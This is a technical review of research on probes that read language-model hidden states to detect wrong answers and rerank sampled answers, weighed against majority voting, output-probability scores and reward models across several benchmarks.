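| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest P(a \| q) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle (samples only) | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's reported 12% gain over greedy search is again relative. The absolute gain is 2.5 percentage points over greedy search and only 1.4 points over picking the most probable answer. Perfect selection would have gained 23.1 points over greedy search, so the probe achieved about a ninth of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gain may be out of reach for any score based on knowledge, because a model that guesses 1,000 times will sometimes be right by accident.

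A deployed system could not reach the probe's 32.0% with the correct answer added, because adding the answer requires knowing it. The result shows how much the probe might gain from better candidates. The extra 8.3 points are more than three times the gain from reranking the existing samples.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point over greedy search, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3. One likely reason is that K weights every pair of candidates equally, whereas selection depends only on which answer ranks first. Ordering the lower half of the list better can raise K a good deal without changing the selected answer. The selection results also leave out P(True), the best of the external scores, so they don't show whether the probe would beat asking the model to check each answer.

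### An earlier test with 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues tried this kind of selection in 2024, on models now well behind the frontier. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that their error-detection probe scored highest. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, greedy search was right 63% of the time, a majority vote 67% and the probe 71%. On mathematics problems, the figures were 55%, 57% and 70%.

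The average combines large gains on some questions with large losses on others. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, but the probe picked Blaenavon. On TriviaQA questions of this kind, where one wrong answer dominates but the right one appears at least once, the probe picked the right answer 53% of the time. A majority vote fails on these questions by definition. But on questions that the model usually gets right, the vote was correct 99% of the time and the probe 89%, because the probe sometimes overruled a correct majority.

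Whether the probe beats a majority vote depends on the model. With the base version of Mistral, the probe scored 62% on TriviaQA and the majority vote scored 65%. Orgad and colleagues offered the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

### Were the external scores strong enough?

Hidden knowledge is defined by comparison with an external score, so a better external score could shrink or eliminate it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that this happens in most cases. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes all 1,200 times, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

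Much of this apparently hidden knowledge can also be recovered from the output probabilities. The margin between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which anyone with access to those probabilities can compute, reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was lower for invalid conclusions, but never low enough for the model to answer "no", so moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead in AUROC shrank in larger versions of Qwen3, from 0.076 to 0.010 with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 with 8 billion.

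Moving the threshold doesn't help a reranker, because the order stays the same. The shrinking lead is more relevant, but it doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, where the probe beat P(True) with all three models. P(True) is the same kind of margin, with "A" and "B" in place of "yes" and "no". The tasks also differ. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, while Gekhman and colleagues asked about obscure facts that the model had to recall. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their result on natural questions.

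Their experiments do suggest that the wording of P(True) deserves more attention. When they had models answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, in one arrangement the 4-billion-parameter model's margin was almost perfectly reversed, with an AUROC of 0.03. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters, but with the more natural "A" for correct. P(True) plainly wasn't reversed in their experiment, but a plain yes-or-no question might still have narrowed the gap.

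Another way to improve ranking by output probability is to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, which P(a | q) scores separately. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The correct openings "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.5, but the model began its reply with "Mos", at 0.31, because each correct opening was less probable on its own. Holtzman and colleagues described this competition between wordings in 2021.

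Yeom and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, far larger than those in *Inside-Out*. They measured the share of wrong answers for which the model had put at least 20% probability on openings of the correct answer. This share rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. These figures overstate how often the model came close to answering correctly. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a correct opening and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence of which full name was more probable. The remaining cases, where the model chose a wrong opening, made up 6% of Qwen's errors and 10% of Llama's.

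A different prompt can also bring out answers that seem unreachable. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. However, they failed to reliably answer ordinary questions about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and about 11–12% with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems visible only in a model's activations.

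Models never wrote some of the answers in 1,000 attempts, but all of those attempts used one prompt, which demanded the bare answer and so left no room to reason. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a follow-up led by Gekhman, found that reasoning lets models reach correct answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise effectively out of reach. The probe's ability to recognise such answers is still interesting, but the models' failure to write them was shown only for that prompt.

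### Does the probe reveal knowledge or add its own?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so some of its success could come from those examples instead of the model. But it is unlikely to have learned the tested facts from them. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test set, and a linear classifier with a few thousand weights can't learn who makes a bus from unrelated questions about spouses and record labels. Any information linking the Volvo B58 to Volvo Buses must therefore come from the model's hidden state.

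However, the probe could have learned what right answers look like. In training, every right example was a greedy reply that matched the database's wording, while every wrong one came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd phrasing and garbled names, so a probe could partly separate the two by how clean the name looks. Relying on this cue would also favour the correct answers added to the test candidates, because they too used the database's wording. That may be why "Volvo Buses" scored 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, although "Volvo Buses" is also the more precise answer. This cue can't explain the whole result, because an added answer had to outscore every wrong candidate, and many of those are also clean names.

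In other settings, surface features can work better than a probe. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten surface features, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short entity names offer fewer such clues, but *Inside-Out* doesn't test how useful those clues would be, because all three of its external scores come from the model's probabilities.

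One way to separate the two explanations is to compare facts that were in a model's training text with facts that can't have been. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, probes for whether an answer is correct scored 71% and 78% on two sets of questions drawn from the training text, but about 51% on two sets about later events. Probes that relied only on the look of an answer should have scored higher on the later questions. The comparison is imperfect, since the later questions came from different sources and Ye and colleagues kept only those that all the models repeatedly failed.

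Many models may also know the same fact, in which case a probe doesn't reveal anything specific to the model that wrote the answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly from the hidden states of another model reading the same question. These mostly did as well as probes on the model's own states. Probes on the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions where the two models differed in correctness, and no better in mathematics. The probes read only the question, so they couldn't have ranked answers to it, but the same comparison could be made for reranking. If a probe on Llama ranked Gemma's answers as well as a probe on Gemma did, the score would amount to an outside assessment of the answers, and a larger model could probably provide a better one.

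## Why can a good error detector be a poor answer selector?

An error detector can do well by identifying which questions a model tends to get wrong, but an answer selector has to rank answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 5% of the time on the other half. Scoring each answer by its question's success rate, 0.95 or 0.05, gives an ECE of zero and an overall AUROC of 0.95. But all answers to a question get the same score, so a selector using these scores can only pick among them at random.

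### A well-calibrated probe that only ties with voting

Real probes can come fairly close to this extreme. Xi and colleagues tested theirs on four sets of factual questions with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe measured confidence far better than the scores the models wrote out. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower, and on TriviaQA with Qwen its overall AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.825 for the written scores.

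They then used the probe to select answers by sampling 32 replies to each question and returning the one with the highest probe score. They compared the result with a majority vote. The last three columns below give the percentage of questions answered correctly. The AUROC figures come from a separate set of ten replies per question. EntityQuestions asks simple questions about people, places and works, and NQ-open is a short-answer version of Natural Questions.

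| Model and benchmark | Overall AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Top probe score | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 84.4 |
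| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 63.1 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA Verified | 0.628 | 0.555 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.2 |

The probe beat the vote in three of eight cases and lost in five, usually by about a point or less. Its largest loss was 3.4 points, on NQ-open with Qwen. Oracle accuracy was 10 to 24 points higher than the probe's in every case. Reading a different layer would not have helped much, since Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers.

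The detector's within-question AUROC explains most of why it selects answers poorly. Pooled over the four benchmarks, it was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. The share of samples that gave the same answer, which is all a vote uses, had a within-question AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral.

The probe carries some information about which answer is right. On TriviaQA, a randomly chosen reply from Qwen was right 72.9% of the time, while the reply the probe scored highest out of ten was right 77.2% of the time. Choosing among replies could only help on the 266 of 1,000 questions that had both right and wrong ones, and on those the gain was about 16 points. However, voting achieves the same gain without a probe.

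Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to estimate confidence instead. They had each model write 20 replies per question, scored the replies with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in each reply with the probe's score. In the reply that named York, for instance, 85 became 66. Another model discarded replies whose wording no longer fitted the new number. They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies, so that it would state such a confidence without access to its activations. With Qwen, this reduced the ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over the other three benchmarks.

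A variant of this method gave every reply its question's average probe score, which removes all differences between replies to the same question. The average ECE on the other three benchmarks fell further, to 0.099 with Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 with Ministral. If those differences had been informative, removing them should have made calibration worse. The result with Ministral is stronger evidence because averaging changed Ministral's labels by 7.7 points on average, while Qwen's labels were already close to the question averages.

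### What a within-question AUROC of 0.65 is worth

A within-question AUROC of 0.65 means that a right answer outscores a wrong one 65% of the time. To be selected, though, it has to outscore all the wrong answers at once. How often that happens depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the average right answer scores d standard deviations higher. Then

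AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to d ≈ 0.54, so the two distributions overlap heavily. With one right answer among n candidates, the chance that it comes top is

P(n) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula takes each score x that the right answer might get, and multiplies its density by the chance that all n − 1 wrong answers score lower. The last column shows what would happen if Qwen's overall AUROC on TriviaQA also held within questions.

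| Candidates | Chance | Within-question AUROC 0.65 | Within-question AUROC 0.948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 88% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 79% |

If a score has a 65% chance of ranking the right answer above any given wrong one, picking the highest-scoring of eight candidates finds the one right answer twice as often as picking at random, but still fails three times out of four. Raising 0.65 to the seventh power gives only 5%, which is too low because the seven comparisons are not independent. When the right answer scores well, it tends to outscore all seven wrong ones.

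Choosing among real samples is usually easier than the table implies, because several of them may be right. Samples also repeat answers, and the scores of replies that give the same answer are probably correlated. The table is therefore a guide to how quickly a weak ranking loses value as wrong candidates accumulate, not a prediction of benchmark accuracy.

These quantities are easy to confuse. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scores four options per question on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It reports an overall AUROC of 0.693 for a direction in the hidden states, compared with 0.578 for output probability. It then states that the right option outscored all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, compared with 33.3% by chance. Chance with four options is 25%, and the matching digits in 0.693 and 69.3% suggest that someone misread the AUROC as a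 share of questions. Under the normal model, a within-question AUROC of 0.693 would put the right option first on about 46% of questions.

### What remains when difficulty is held constant

Another way to separate the two abilities is to test a detector only on questions of similar difficulty. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b, each TriviaQA question ten times. They kept only the questions the model got right about half the time, so the question alone gave little indication of whether an answer was correct. They then trained the neural network Azaria and Mitchell had used, always testing it on questions from a quiz website left out of training.

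The network's average accuracy was between 55% and 60%, depending on the model and layer, where guessing would give about 50%. On Azaria and Mitchell's own true and false sentences, the same network had reached 83% with Llama 2. Some of this drop is due to implausible falsehoods in the original data, such as the claim that zebras fly. But when Servedio and colleagues replaced the false sentences with ones that the model itself found likely, accuracy fell only to 77%, so most of the drop has other causes. Difficulty may well be one. Others may be that the answers came from the models instead of templates, and that the dataset appears to contain the answers without their questions, which would have made them harder to judge.

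Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* directly compares answers to the same question. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT on logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Ouro-RLTT has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model stated an answer.

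On the first set of puzzles, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Its advantage was much smaller over two simple facts about each puzzle, the lengths of its proof and prompt, which together reached 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities and facts about the puzzle did as well as the hidden states (0.681 and 0.683).

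However, the probe detected more than difficulty. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle from the second set, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Kirin then investigated what the probe was detecting. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model took longer to reach the right answer than the wrong one. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came first, and in 52% of the others, so it seems to have mainly detected that the model was reaching a conclusion quickly. This was also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

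Kirin also tested reranking, using a probe applied to each finished answer. The test had 39 puzzles with four sampled answers each, at least one of them right and one wrong. The probe picked a right answer for 34 puzzles, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer contained a final-answer line, picked a right one for 35. Surface features worked this well because 34 of the 39 groups contained an answer that never reached a readable conclusion, and in 26 of those groups every answer that did reach one was right.

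Kirin then resampled until every answer had a readable conclusion. On 32 puzzles of this kind, the probe was right 27 times, surface features 24 times and random choice 20.7 times on average. The probe may have a real advantage over surface features, but 32 puzzles are too few to tell.

The same signal was more useful for abstention. When the system answered only the 70% of cases with the highest scores, its accuracy was 92.6% using scores from a probe on the hidden states and 88.4% using scores from surface features. Abstention involves comparing answers to different questions, so recognising hard puzzles helps. But once all four samples were finished, the early probe was redundant given a baseline that included their agreement.

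None of Kirin's attempts to improve the answers themselves worked:

- Adding a direction to the hidden states during generation, with seven ways of choosing the direction, never raised success consistently.
- Copying the computation partway through and perturbing the copies found a right answer in 61% of cases, while the same number of ordinary samples found one in 75%. This test had only four tasks.
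- Giving extra loops to the puzzles that the probe marked as hard did no better than assigning them at random.
- Light training to make the model respond to a chosen direction brought no clear benefit either.

Most of these experiments were small, so other methods may still work. But the experiments show that being able to read correctness from hidden states does not by itself provide a way to produce correct answers.

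### Training on pairs

Xi and colleagues trained their probe on about one reply per question, so the training data rarely or never included both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In this pointwise training, each answer counts separately, and the loss is lowest when right answers score high and wrong ones score low, regardless of which question they answer. As a result, the probe may mostly measure how familiar a question is.

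Pairwise training uses only comparisons within a question. For two answers A and B with hidden states hA and hB, the score is

s(A, B) = w · (hA − hB),

and the probability that A is the better answer is σ(s), using the same σ as in an ordinary probe. If A is right and B is wrong, training minimises −log σ(w · (hA − hB)). A question with three right and seven wrong samples provides 21 such pairs, while one with ten right samples provides none. There is no constant term, since it would cancel. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the order in which the answers appear cannot matter. Kirin had found in earlier work that a pairwise scorer without this property learned to prefer whichever answer came first.

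Both kinds of training produce a list of weights w, and we can rank several answers by sorting them by w · h, where h is an answer's hidden state. An invented example with only two numbers per hidden state shows how the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The first number mostly tracks how familiar the question seems, and the second mostly tracks how well the answer fits the question. Familiarity varies a little between sampled answers because each one follows different reasoning.

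| Answer | Familiarity | Fit | Pointwise score (weights 2 and 0.5) | Pairwise score (weights 0.1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow (right) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| York (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

The pointwise weights are sensible for detecting errors across questions, where familiarity varies widely and is highly informative. Among the answers to one question, the remaining variation in familiarity is mostly noise, and the large weight on familiarity amplifies that noise enough for York to score highest.

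Yudin found, using real data, that a pointwise classifier with a higher AUROC could be worse at selecting answers than a pairwise probe with a lower one. The probe summarises each answer by the mean, standard deviation and final-token value of the activations at eight layers, compressed to 6,144 numbers in all.

On TriviaQA, with four samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pairwise probe was right on 56.4% of questions and the majority vote on 51.3%. Both figures varied by 3.9 points between three runs, although they may have risen and fallen together. When at least one sample was right, the probe picked a right one 91.2% of the time, and the same figures imply about 83% for the vote. Both rates are inflated by questions where all four samples were right, since any choice would then be correct.

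A vote among four samples is also a weak baseline, since it often ends in a tie. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe scored 2.1 points higher than the vote with two samples, where any disagreement is a tie. With four samples, the gain was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

Training pairs help only if they resemble the candidates the probe will later rank. Kirin trained a pairwise probe on answers from public datasets in five domains, where many of the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of right ones. The probe ranked one of the best candidates first up to 64% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. On the model's own sampled answers to 16 questions, its AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, which is no better than chance. Detecting corrupted answers evidently differs from detecting the mistakes a model makes naturally.

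### What it takes to overrule a majority

Since a majority vote is free once the samples exist, the practical question for a selector is whether it should overrule the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, provide a simple way to keep accounts. Overruling the vote is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases,

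change in accuracy = (R − D) / N.

The experiment used three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples per question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the samples included a right answer in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was available only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector could gain at most 9.3 percentage points.

A realistic selector also has far more chances to do harm than good, because out of every 100 questions, the majority vote is right on about 78 and wrong but correctable on about 9. A selector that corrected half of the correctable votes would gain 4.65 points, but it would lose that entire gain if it also overturned 6% of the right votes. The probe of Orgad and colleagues would have had trouble meeting this standard, because it overruled too many correct majorities.

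In Xi and colleagues' results, the room for improvement depends on the benchmark. When the vote among Qwen's 32 samples was wrong, the samples included a right answer 47% of the time on TriviaQA and 40% on NQ-open, but only 20% on EntityQuestions and 18% on SimpleQA Verified. When a model is consistently wrong, its activations may not reveal the error either. On a multiple-choice test, Qwen sometimes chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, and the probe's average score for those answers was 0.67.

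Ma and Zhang compared three ways of producing a new answer, rather than testing probes. Each method overruled the vote only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on the same alternative. More reasoning from the same model hardly ever overruled the vote. Programs that the model wrote and a computer executed did better. They produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases when at least five attempts had to agree, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions when at least six did. The two thresholds have similar effects on accuracy, so accuracy alone would not show that the stricter one never spoiled a right answer.

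The third way was to ask a different model. More accurate models corrected up to 9 cases in 100. But for the weakest of the three models, combining its vote with a stronger model's answers was less accurate than using the stronger model alone, even with only eight samples. A reranker built on a small model's activations may likewise be less accurate than a larger model used alone.

### Using the score as a weight

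A selector that returns the highest-scoring answer relies entirely on one score, which may be high by luck. A weighted vote uses the scores more cautiously. It returns the answer a with the largest total

W(a) = sum of wᵢ over the samples i that gave answer a,

where wᵢ is a weight based on the score of sample i. Suppose that three samples say Glasgow, with scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, and two say York, with scores of 0.67 and 0.35. York has the highest single score. With the scores as weights, Glasgow wins by 1.73 to 1.02. If a third sample now says York with a score of 0.30, an ordinary vote is tied, but the weighted vote still favours Glasgow, by 1.73 to 1.32.

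Weighting votes by score also makes a question-level signal harmless. If all the samples for a question have the same score, a weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one, whereas picking the top score means choosing at random.

The best-known method of this kind is confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), which Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, describe and use as a baseline. Its score is P(True), and the scores sᵢ become weights through

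wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

The temperature T sets how much the scores count. A very small T gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring sample, and a very large T gives every sample the same weight. CISC matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with over 40% fewer samples on average.

Xi and colleagues made the comparison on TriviaQA with 16 samples, using the scores written out by the model they had trained to imitate the probe.

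| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 79.05% |
| Oracle | 87.19% |

The weighted vote beat picking the highest-confidence answer by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). It beat an ordinary vote by about 0.5 points (interval −0.1 to 1.0), so it may have no advantage over ordinary voting. Weighting votes by such a score is still safer than picking the answer with the highest score.

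A ranker can also combine agreement with other evidence. Marina and colleagues propose one that uses five features and no activations from the answering model. Two features are an answer's length and its vote count relative to the leading answer's. A third measures how close the answer's meaning is to that of the average answer, and the other two measure how consistent the reasoning behind it is. Training is mainly pairwise, with more weight given to pairs whose order matters most for the full ranking.

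With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this ranker improved accuracy over an ordinary vote by a relative 6.8% on PopQA (questions about entities), 8.0% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and 3.6% on mathematics problems. On PopQA, the ranker did better with 18 samples than a vote did with 99. It also did better than CISC on both sets of factual questions. An ordinary vote is therefore not the strongest method that works without activations, so a probe that only matches a vote is still behind the strongest one.

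### Why did one probe beat the vote and another only tie?

In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, choosing answers with a probe was more accurate than a majority vote with all three models, by 1.7 points on average. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, it was less accurate with both models, by about half a point on average. Neither paper includes an experiment that isolates the cause, so the explanations below are inferences from the published numbers.

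Most of the difference seems to come from the vote. The table gives accuracy averaged over Gekhman and colleagues' three models, and over Xi and colleagues' four benchmarks with Qwen.

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Xi and colleagues (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 21.2 | 37.6 |
| Majority vote | 22.0 (+0.8) | 41.2 (+3.6) |
| Top probe score | 23.7 (+2.5) | 40.6 (+3.1) |

Both probes improved on a single reply by about the same amount. The comparison is rough, because the single reply is the greedy one in the first column and a random sample in the second, and greedy replies tend to be slightly better. But the vote gained far more in Xi and colleagues' experiment. A plausible reason is that they used reasoning models, which can reach the same answer through many different lines of thought. A vote adds up the support from all of them, which no single reply can do. Gekhman and colleagues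 had their models answer without reasoning. A vote over 1,000 such answers mostly recovers the model's most probable answer, which greedy search usually finds anyway. If this explanation is right, a probe can help most when models answer without reasoning, which is now less common for hard questions.

Training may also have played a part. Gekhman and colleagues used pointwise training, but with one right and one wrong answer to each question, which gives it some of the advantages of pairwise training. Yudin's results support this explanation. Balanced data isn't sufficient, though. Servedio and colleagues also used training data that was about half right and half wrong for each question, and their classifier still did little better than guessing.

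The probe's position is a weaker explanation. Xi and colleagues' probe read the last token before the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe could score answers the model had never generated, so it must have read hidden states that included the answer. Orgad and colleagues found the signal strongest at the answer itself. But Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last token of the answer and an average over all its tokens, and the one they chose was always close to the best.

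The type of question doesn't explain much either. EntityQuestions is the benchmark most like Gekhman and colleagues' questions about spouses, authors and record labels. On it, the probe scored 0.9 points higher than the vote with Qwen and 0.6 points lower with Ministral. With 1,000 questions, differences this small could easily be noise.

The explanation from training would be easy to test, because Xi and colleagues already had 20 replies to each of 15,000 training questions, and many of those questions must have both right and wrong replies. They could refit the probe on pairs of right and wrong replies to the same question, then repeat the selection with the same 32 samples. This would show how much of the tie with voting is due to the training data and how much to the hidden states.

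## Does reranking by hidden states improve multi-step reasoning?

A worked solution gives a probe many more hidden states to score than a short factual answer. The name of a bus maker takes a few tokens, while a solution to a mathematics problem often takes hundreds. A solution may also be sound for four lines and go wrong in the fifth, and a score that reacted to the fifth line could be used to reject it. But majority voting also tends to work better on multi-step problems than on short factual questions, so a method that only beats a single sample may still be worse than a vote.

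The other natural comparison is with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers by reading their text. Reward models usually have billions of parameters, so a small probe would be useful even if it performed only as well.

### Scoring every token

SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, reads every token of a solution. It joins the token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector, which has about 135,000 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. One list of weights turns this vector into a token score rₜ. A second list turns it into a number gₜ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The solution's score is the weighted average

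R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Training fits both lists of weights together using only whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to mark the important tokens. Guo and colleagues used 6,000 questions per benchmark, with eight solutions to each. Removing the gₜ lowered average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%. Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions gave 57.0%, no better than ordinary training, possibly because the data already contained several solutions to each question.

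The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with one sample, and with the best of 16 samples according to each of three scores. Skywork is a general reward model with 8 billion parameters. Eurus has 7 billion, and Guo and colleagues trained it further on the same solutions as SWIFT.

| Benchmark | One sample | Skywork | Eurus, trained further | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
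| MATH | 47.2 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 47.6 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.2 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 82.4 |

Guo and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral, with 4, 16 and 64 samples. Averaged over all these settings, SWIFT was the most accurate scorer on every benchmark. Its lead over the further-trained Eurus ranged from 0.1 points on CoinFlip, a simple yes-or-no task, to 8.0 points on code.

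These comparisons leave out majority voting. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) gives a rough idea of what a vote would achieve. It reports that a majority vote over 24 samples from the same Llama model scored 91.8% on GSM8K and 51.6% on MATH. SWIFT's best-of-16 is about two points lower on GSM8K and eight points higher on MATH. However, the prompts and test questions differed, and the model was weaker on MATH in *ARBITER* even before voting. SWIFT clearly beats a single sample and usually beats text-based reward models, but it is unclear whether it beats a majority vote.

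### Reading only the end of a solution

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) directly compares voting with LiLaVe (Lightweight Latent Verifier). LiLaVe uses the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 states in total. A classifier built from decision trees uses each state and its position to estimate how likely the final answer is to be correct, and the solution's score is the average of the 80 estimates. Training used 1,000 questions per benchmark, with solutions sampled at five temperatures and labelled by whether their final answers were correct.

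LiLaVe detected errors by Llama 3.1 8B about as well as much larger reward models did. On MATH, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for two reward models with 8 billion parameters and 0.67 for the probability of the final tokens. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.86, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.78, in the same order. Piotrowski and colleagues describe AUROC as directly related to success at best-of-N. But they seem to have computed these figures from one greedy answer per question, in which case every comparison is between answers to different questions.

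Piotrowski and colleagues then tested selection with up to 16 samples on MATH, a set of linear equations and two versions of GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. With more samples, picking the highest-scoring solution became worse than a plain majority vote. They suggest this is because each extra sample is another chance to draw a wrong solution that the classifier scores highly. A vote weighted by LiLaVe's scores did best on all four benchmarks. Its lead over a plain vote was largest on MATH but small on both versions of GSM-Symbolic, where it shrank further with more samples.

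LiLaVe's scores can also determine when a model should try again. In conditional self-correction, the model writes one solution, and if the score is below a threshold, it gets a second prompt saying that the solution is wrong and asking for a new one. Sending this prompt after every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the model abandoned many correct answers. Sending it only after low-scoring solutions improved accuracy clearly on linear equations and the harder version of GSM-Symbolic, and slightly elsewhere. These gains are somewhat inflated because they depend on choosing the best threshold, which differed between benchmarks. One possible threshold is never to self-correct, so the best one can't do worse than leaving the answers alone.

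A similar rule, which holds a vote only if the first solution scores poorly, matched or beat ordinary voting on small sampling budgets. Both rules are meant to identify questions that need more work, so a score that mainly reflects difficulty is enough. LiLaVe's score does partly reflect difficulty, since even the hidden state at a solution's first token, when the model has hardly begun, predicted correctness better than chance.

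### Scoring each step

A score for the whole solution can't stop a model from building on an early mistake. The usual remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step from its text. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) propose a smaller alternative, a transformer probe with fewer than 10 million parameters. The probe reads every token's hidden states from all layers, averages its results over the tokens in a step, and returns the probability that the step is correct.

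Ni and colleagues used training labels for individual steps rather than whole solutions. They had the model write three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, one step per line. A judge that saw the reference answer then marked each step right or wrong. The judge was either the larger model DeepSeek-R1 or the model under study. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts were about 90% to 95% accurate when compared with human labels.

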